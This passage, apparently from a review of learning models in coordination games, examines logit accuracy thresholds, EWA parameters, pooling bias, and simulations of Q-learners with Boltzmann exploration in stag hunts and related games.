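We can use the deviation rates to estimate how close real players come to the point where an outcome disappears. Game 2 has no outcome that everyone likes best, so we ask whether all-a, the outcome the groups settled on, could survive at the accuracy they showed. If the players respond only to the last round and count forgone payoffs in full, their effective accuracy is λ.

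The logit conditions for Game 2's two types give an equilibrium near all-a only if λ is above about 0.058 per point. At 0.05, players who began at all-a would drift to b. When a was the better reply, B players deviated from it 18% of the time and A players 1.4%. With others deviating at these rates, a deviation lost a B player about 21 points and an A player about 49, which implies a λ of 0.07 for B players and 0.086 for A players. Both types were therefore accurate enough to sustain all-a, but their λ was only 20% to 50% above the threshold. These estimates are rough because the deviation rates combine rounds with different losses and include any deliberate deviations. Still, they suggest that the thresholds in the equations of average play fall within the range of human accuracy.

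The size of λ depends on the units in which payoffs are expressed, so a value of 0.07 is not necessarily small. One point was worth HK$1, or about 13 US cents, if the computer drew that round for payment, and it drew two rounds out of 200. λ is therefore about 0.55 per US dollar of a round's prize, or about 55 per dollar of expected earnings. Goeree and Holt's estimate for their effort game, 0.14 per penny, equals 14 per dollar, which is about 26 times the first figure and a quarter of the second. Comparing λ alone therefore does not show which group chose more accurately.

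Converting everything into one currency only partly solves the problem, because the same λ can be high enough in one game and too low in another. It is better to compare the ratio of effective accuracy to each game's threshold, which has no units. This ratio is about 1.2 for B players in Game 2. To have the same ratio in Guo's game, where the threshold is 0.87, a pair would need an effective accuracy of about 1.04.

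Some of what looks like error in choosing may be error in judging what the options are worth. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* reports an experiment in which small valuation errors accounted for roughly half of the noise in people's strategic behaviour. In the paper's theory, even small valuation errors leave a game with one equilibrium instead of several, which small logit errors do not do in Guo's game.

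### How long people remember

Over 92% of choices in Lim and Neary's experiment were best replies to the previous round, but this does not establish that people have very short memories. Once a group has spent 50 rounds at the same outcome, the best reply to the last round is also the best reply to all 50, so only the rounds around a change can separate short memories from long ones. The design also encouraged short memories by removing older results from the screen.

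Cheung and Friedman, in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted a belief-learning model to people playing games with a variety of payoffs. Some behaved like fictitious players, who give every past round equal weight, some responded only to the latest round, and others fell in between. A model that assumed one typical player fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

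For EWA, Camerer and Ho report values of φ from about 0.8 to 1 across three sets of experimental data, with a weight on forgone payoffs, η, of around 0.5. People in those experiments therefore lost up to about a fifth of their old attractions each round. Varying φ within this range does not change the effective accuracy of a learner who averages payoffs. But a summing belief learner with λ = 0.1 could easily sustain C in Guo's game at the upper end of the range but not at the lower end.

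Camerer and Ho's estimates of κ range from pure summing to pure averaging, so they leave open whether forgetting reduces people's effective accuracy at all.

*Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games* applied the rule to games in which payoffs depend on the group's lowest or median effort, allowing for two kinds of player and for parameters that change over time. The players differed from one another, but their parameters changed very little. This gives little support to the idea that accuracy climbs steadily from zero as people gain experience. Lim and Neary's players did deviate less over time, but summing alone could explain that. Logit choice fitted at least as well as a rule in which choice probabilities follow a power of the scores, and usually better.

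Players' choices clearly depend on some kind of memory. Camerer and colleagues fitted several rules to 70% of the players in each experiment and used them to predict the choices of the remaining 30%. The table shows how often players chose each rule's most likely option, in the game with equilibria at 3 and 12 and in a game where payoffs depend on the median effort.

| Rule | Game with equilibria at 3 and 12 | Median-effort game |
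|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 7% | 14% |
| Logit equilibrium, without learning | 5% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45% | 74% |
| Belief learning | 25% | 82% |
| EWA | 47% | 79% |

Logit equilibrium did worse than guessing in the first game because its predictions cannot depend on history. Of the ten groups that played this game, the five that began with a median below 7 all moved toward 3, and the five that began above 7 all moved toward 12, so a single set of choice probabilities cannot describe both. The comparison between reinforcement and belief learning is less conclusive, since each did better in one of the two games.

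Parameters that fit one game also carry over imperfectly to others. Camerer and colleagues made seven games share every EWA parameter except λ, which could differ from game to game. Sharing these parameters lowered the typical probability that EWA assigned to people's actual choices by about 8%, compared with about 31% for reinforcement learning.

### Why different learners can look the same

λ, φ and κ describe different things, but their effects overlap so much in practice that very different sets of values can fit the same choices. Once experience N has settled, λ and κ affect choice only through λ[1 − φ(1 − κ)], the weight on the newest payoff. A learner who sums payoffs with a low λ can therefore behave exactly like one who averages them with a high λ. The two can differ only in the first few rounds, where researchers must also estimate the initial attractions.

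The following belief learners all have an effective accuracy of 2 in Guo's game. Their partner has played C for a long time and then plays D.

| φ | Payoffs | λ | Chance of C before the first D | After one D | After three Ds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | summed | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.9 | averaged | 2 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | summed | 1 | 99.8% | 27% | 0.2% |

No amount of data from settled play could separate the first two learners, because while both players keep choosing C, a faster forgetter with a higher λ behaves exactly like a slower forgetter with a lower λ. The third learner is easy to recognise, but only if the partner deviates. Forgetting is therefore hard to measure in coordination games, where groups often settle within a few rounds and later rounds provide little new information.

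The overlap between λ and κ is only a limited problem for the rest points, because researchers can estimate effective accuracy (the weight on the newest payoff divided by 1 − φ) without knowing whether people sum or average payoffs. They do need to know this to predict what would happen if people forgot faster. Estimation is also difficult when players are accurate, because they make very few mistakes. A group of eight belief learners settled at C with an effective accuracy of 2 would choose D only about twice in total over 75 rounds.

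In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) simulated players whose learning rules he knew and tested whether four of the usual statistical methods could identify those rules. All four had difficulty. A model that fits an experiment well may therefore describe a process that the players did not use.

The parameters may also change during an experiment. Salmon concluded that typical tests have little power to reject a wrong model, then designed the experiment in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games* to collect more revealing data. The results supported the view that people change their decision rule as they play. If they do, a fixed φ would be an average over several ways of learning and might not describe any of them.

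### What happens when researchers pool unlike people

Many studies fit one set of parameters to everyone's choices at once. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, shows that this can severely bias the results in favour of reinforcement learning if people differ. The bias affects both comparisons of how well separate models fit and estimates from mixed models such as EWA.

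Such a bias can arise even when nobody learns anything. Suppose half of the players choose C 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. In the combined data, players who have just chosen C choose it again 82% of the time, while those who have just chosen D switch to C only 18% of the time. If everyone meets random partners, the partners' past choices cannot explain this gap. In a model that assumes all players are identical, the gap appears to come from the players' own past choices, as though choosing C had strengthened the habit of choosing C. In EWA, this lowers the estimate of η.

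The error would matter for the theory because reinforcement learners can sustain the efficient outcome in Guo's game at a lower effective accuracy than belief learners. An estimate of η that is too low can therefore make C look easier to sustain than it is. Wilcox finds that letting parameters vary between people can greatly reduce the bias, even if the estimation method describes that variation incorrectly.

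Pooling can also mislead about memory, even when the average is correct. Suppose that people sum payoffs with λ = 0.1, and that half of them keep 95% of their attractions each round while the other half keep 65%. The average learner keeps 80%, which gives an effective accuracy of 0.5, too low to sustain C in Guo's game. But two long-memory players each have an effective accuracy of 2 and can stay at C, while two short-memory players each have 0.29 and cannot. An analyst who fitted a single typical player would wrongly predict that no pair could keep the efficient outcome. Cheung and Friedman's players differed enough in memory to make this error a realistic danger.

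## Computer simulations of learners

Simulations can apply the same learning rule to averaged choices, as in the equations of average play, or to the single choice a learner sees each round. They can therefore directly test whether the outcomes in the equations still occur when chance decides what each learner sees.

### Learning from batches and from single rounds

In the simulations by Pangallo and colleagues, players keep their choice probabilities fixed for a batch of rounds and then update once, using the batch's average. A batch of one round is ordinary play, and an infinitely large batch gives the equations of average play.

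Galla and Farmer justify the infinite batch as an approximation for players who change their behaviour slowly compared with how often they play. They generated their games at random, with 50 options per player in the 2011 version. They later found a close match between smoothed and random play, but given how the games were made, this is only indirect evidence about a stag hunt.

Pangallo and colleagues directly test the coordination game that pays 6 for matching on the first option and 1 for matching on the second. Their learners have λ = 1 and φ = 0.9, and start with 10% and 5% chances of choosing the first option. Averaged play then leads to the outcome that pays 1, but sampled play can reach the one that pays 6. They conclude that luck helps only early in a run.

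In round 1, there is a 14.5% chance that at least one player picks the first option, and a player who sees this picks it in the next round about 97% of the time. After both players have chosen the second option for ten rounds, the chance that either tries the first falls to about 0.1% per round.

Pangallo and colleagues describe this learning as path dependent, in contrast to Young's model, where the starting point eventually stops mattering. The contrast holds only for runs of practical length. Because these learners forget, their chance of trying the first option never falls below about 1 in 11,000 per round, so they too would eventually leave the outcome they had settled on. The example can't show whether luck helps players reach an efficient outcome that is not risk-dominant, because the first option is both efficient and risk-dominant.

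*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) examines a pair of learners that starts exactly on the border between two basins. The learners play the Hawk-Dove game, in which each player does best by choosing the option the other doesn't. Swapping the labels of one player's options turns it into a coordination game. The learners forget nothing, and both begin with a 10% chance of choosing Hawk.

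Under averaged play, this pair reaches a 50:50 mixture and stays there. Under sampled play, the tie soon breaks, and one player ends up always choosing Hawk and the other always Dove. Chance alone determines who gets which role. Larger batches delay the split, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. At the accuracy used, the equations imply that a batch ten times as large delays the split by about 460 more updates.

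### Chance near the threshold

Sampling matters more when the efficient outcome is close to disappearing. In Guo's game, it disappears at an effective accuracy k of about 0.87. Suppose two belief learners sum their payoffs with φ = 0.9 and k = 0.9. The equations have a rest point where each plays D 14% of the time, and the dividing point is at 27%. If both happen to play D two rounds in a row, they move past the dividing point. Leaving the outcome near D would take about 12 rounds in a row in which both play C.

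Longer memories make the efficient outcome more stable at the same k, as in Williams's model. With φ = 0.99, the pair would need about 17 rounds of D instead of two to leave it.

The table gives rough estimates of how long it takes a pair to go from a 100% chance of choosing C to a 50% chance of choosing D. The estimates for sampled play treat the random deviations in each round as normally distributed.

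| Share kept, φ | k = 0.85, averaged | k = 0.85, sampled | k = 0.9, averaged | k = 0.9, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 rounds | 180 rounds | never | 240 rounds |
| 0.99 | 3,600 rounds | 3,000 rounds | never | 20,000 rounds |

With φ = 0.9, sampled pairs abandon C about as quickly above the threshold as below it, so an observer could hardly tell whether the efficient outcome still existed. But with φ = 0.99, they take over six times as long to abandon C above the threshold as below it.

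The averaged figures at k = 0.85 are also large, although C is no longer stable there. Scores change very slowly near where the rest point used to be, and for most of the wait the pair chooses C about 80% of the time. Such a pair could choose mostly C throughout a 75-round laboratory session.

The threshold has no visible effect on learners who remember only the last round. Their long-run share of D rises from 68% at k = 0.8 to 70% at k = 0.9. In averaged play, by contrast, a pair that starts at C ends up choosing D 95% of the time at k = 0.8 and 14% at k = 0.9.

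Pangallo and colleagues saw a similar blurring when they plotted long-run behaviour against the forgetting rate. Changes that were sharp with large batches became gradual with small ones. They show this only for games in which one player wants to match and the other does not, and they say a systematic study of noise was beyond their scope.

### Q-learning with logit exploration

Many simulations of learners come from computer science, where a common rule is Q-learning. In its general form, the learner estimates everything an action will eventually earn, including later rewards. The studies of simple repeated games drop the later rewards, so the learner keeps a score Q for each option from past payoffs alone. After a payoff r, the score becomes

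Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α[r − Q(t)]

A learner with learning rate α moves the old score a fraction α of the way to the payoff. If C has a score of 2 and then yields a payoff of 4, a learner with α = 0.1 raises the score to 2.2. The learner then makes a logit choice with an accuracy of 1/T. Computer scientists call this Boltzmann exploration and T the temperature.

Rearranging the update gives Q(t + 1) = (1 − α)Q(t) + αr. In EWA terms, the share kept, φ, is 1 − α and κ is 0, so the learner averages payoffs. The effective accuracy is therefore 1/T whatever α is. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, reach the same conclusion by measuring time in units that absorb the learning rate, as does *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021). With this accuracy, the efficient outcome in Guo's game survives if T is below about 1.15.

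The learning rate still matters in sampled play. The estimates in the table also apply to Q-learners with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and temperatures of 1/k, as long as they update both options every round.

An ordinary Q-learner updates only the option it has just chosen. Kianercy and Galstyan instead let the learner sample its options many times between updates and then update all of them. They also mention the alternative of making each update larger in proportion to how rarely the learner chooses the option. Without either correction, the rest points stay the same, because a score still stops changing only when it equals the option's average payoff. But a rarely chosen option keeps an outdated score for longer, which can change the path that play takes.

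Kianercy and Galstyan prove that at any positive temperature, averaged play in a two-option game between two players always settles at a rest point. In coordination games, only one rest point remains above a critical temperature, as in Guo's model. In their stag hunt, two stag hunters get 6 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If the players choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Stag is the better choice whenever the other player hunts it more than 40% of the time, so it is risk-dominant as well as efficient. Solving their equation shows that the hare outcome disappears at a temperature of about 0.73, so exploration helps these players even though the game is a stag hunt.

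They also state that the rest point that survives high temperatures corresponds to the risk-dominant outcome. This is true for symmetric games but not always for unequal ones. In the game built earlier from Zhang's conditions, players with equal accuracy follow the surviving rest point to C, although D is risk-dominant.

Kianercy and Galstyan conclude that experiments with coordination games should reveal more about how people learn, because a small change in exploration can change which outcomes exist. Most laboratory studies of learning had used games with a single equilibrium, such as matching pennies, where exploration barely affects the rest point.

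### Raising exploration and lowering it again

Programmers often change the amount of exploration during a run. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated two common schedules. In the first, exploration starts high and falls steadily to zero, much like the slow rise in accuracy that theorists use to select an equilibrium. In the second, exploration starts low, peaks halfway through and falls back to zero.

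They applied the second schedule to a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| Own choice | Other plays stag | Other plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 1.5 |

Hare is risk-dominant here. The learners began near the stag outcome, moved to the hare outcome as exploration increased, and stayed there after exploration had returned to zero. Similarly, a pair in Guo's game stays at D after a long enough period of low accuracy. If both players explore equally, the stag outcome disappears at an exploration rate of about 0.36, when each player still hunts stag 82% of the time.

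Leonardos and Piliouras define the exploration rate as the forgetting rate divided by the accuracy, which is 1/k for a summing learner. But they derive their equations from the averaging form of Q-learning, where the rate should be the temperature alone. The result has the same shape either way, but their definition wrongly implies that a Q-learner could cause the switch just by forgetting faster.

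Exploration by one player can be enough to move both players from C to D. If two players in Guo's game are at C with k = 2 and one starts choosing at random, D has the higher expected payoff for the other, who gradually shifts to choosing D 73% of the time. When the first player stops exploring, D is the best reply, and both players end up choosing it.

This argument requires D to be the better choice for both players against a coin-tosser. Leonardos and Piliouras use that condition in their theorem, but they describe it in the text as the players having aligned interests, which is not equivalent. In the game built from Zhang's conditions, both players prefer matching on C, but only the column player does better with D against a coin-tosser. In games that fail the condition, the final outcome can depend on when and how much each player explores, as it did in Leonardos and Piliouras's simulations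 of two players with opposite favourites.

Temporary exploration can also move players from a poor outcome to a better one if the better one is risk-dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any number M, however large, there are games in which temporary exploration eventually multiplies every player's payoff by at least M, and others in which it divides every player's payoff by at least M. In a larger simulation, with ten options per player, they started learners near each of the 100 combinations of options. After one cycle of exploration, all the learners reached the combination with the highest potential. That combination isn't necessarily the best for the players, since in Guo's game the potential is highest at D.

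All of these simulations used averaged play, with a very large number of rounds between changes in the players' choice probabilities, so they illustrate the equations but do not test whether they hold when play is random. The estimates for sampled play suggest that learners with short memories would often leave the efficient outcome before exploration reached the threshold.

### Risk-averse learners and games that change

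More recent work studies learners whose choices also affect the situation they will face next. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give learners a bonus for keeping their choices varied. If z is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another, v is the difference in their estimated values, and h is the strength of exploration, then

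dz/dt = v − hz

Guo's equation for the gap between attractions has the same form, with the forgetting rate in place of h, so the bonus has the same effect as forgetting.

Geng and colleagues applied this rule to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' choices change the environment. Moderate exploration removed the outcome in which the players defect, and could leave a cooperative outcome as the only stable one. These learners also valued future payoffs, which may explain the apparent conflict with Guo's result. Exploration weakened a strong preference for defection and so helped preserve a prosperous environment, in which cooperation was worth more.

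Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) combine noise with risk aversion in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They base a learning method on a form of quantal response equilibrium for risk-averse players. One version values uncertain payoffs with the formula that Mohammadi and colleagues use, setting β to −τ, so a higher τ means more risk aversion.

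In Guo's game with logit errors and an accuracy of 2, this equilibrium has an efficient outcome only if τ is below about 0.41. At τ = 0.4, players at that outcome choose D 0.5% of the time, but each responds as though the other chose it 5.5% of the time. Players this risk-averse consider an even gamble between 4 and −2 no better than a certain loss of about 0.5. Without errors, risk aversion could not remove the efficient outcome, because a partner who always chooses C poses no risk.

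Gonzales and colleagues value this kind of equilibrium partly because only one remains when there is enough noise and risk aversion, which makes learning more stable. In Guo's game, the remaining equilibrium is the safe outcome. In Gonzales and colleagues' tests on coordination tasks, their method performed competitively when learners played with partners trained alongside them. With unfamiliar partners, it was much more robust than methods based on Nash equilibrium.

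Besides having a different attitude to risk from EWA, their method estimates future payoffs in every situation and computes an equilibrium from those estimates, which an EWA learner never does. In a stag hunt with several moves, a player may also be able to see whether the partner is heading for the stag before committing, which reduces the risk that makes D attractive in Guo's game.
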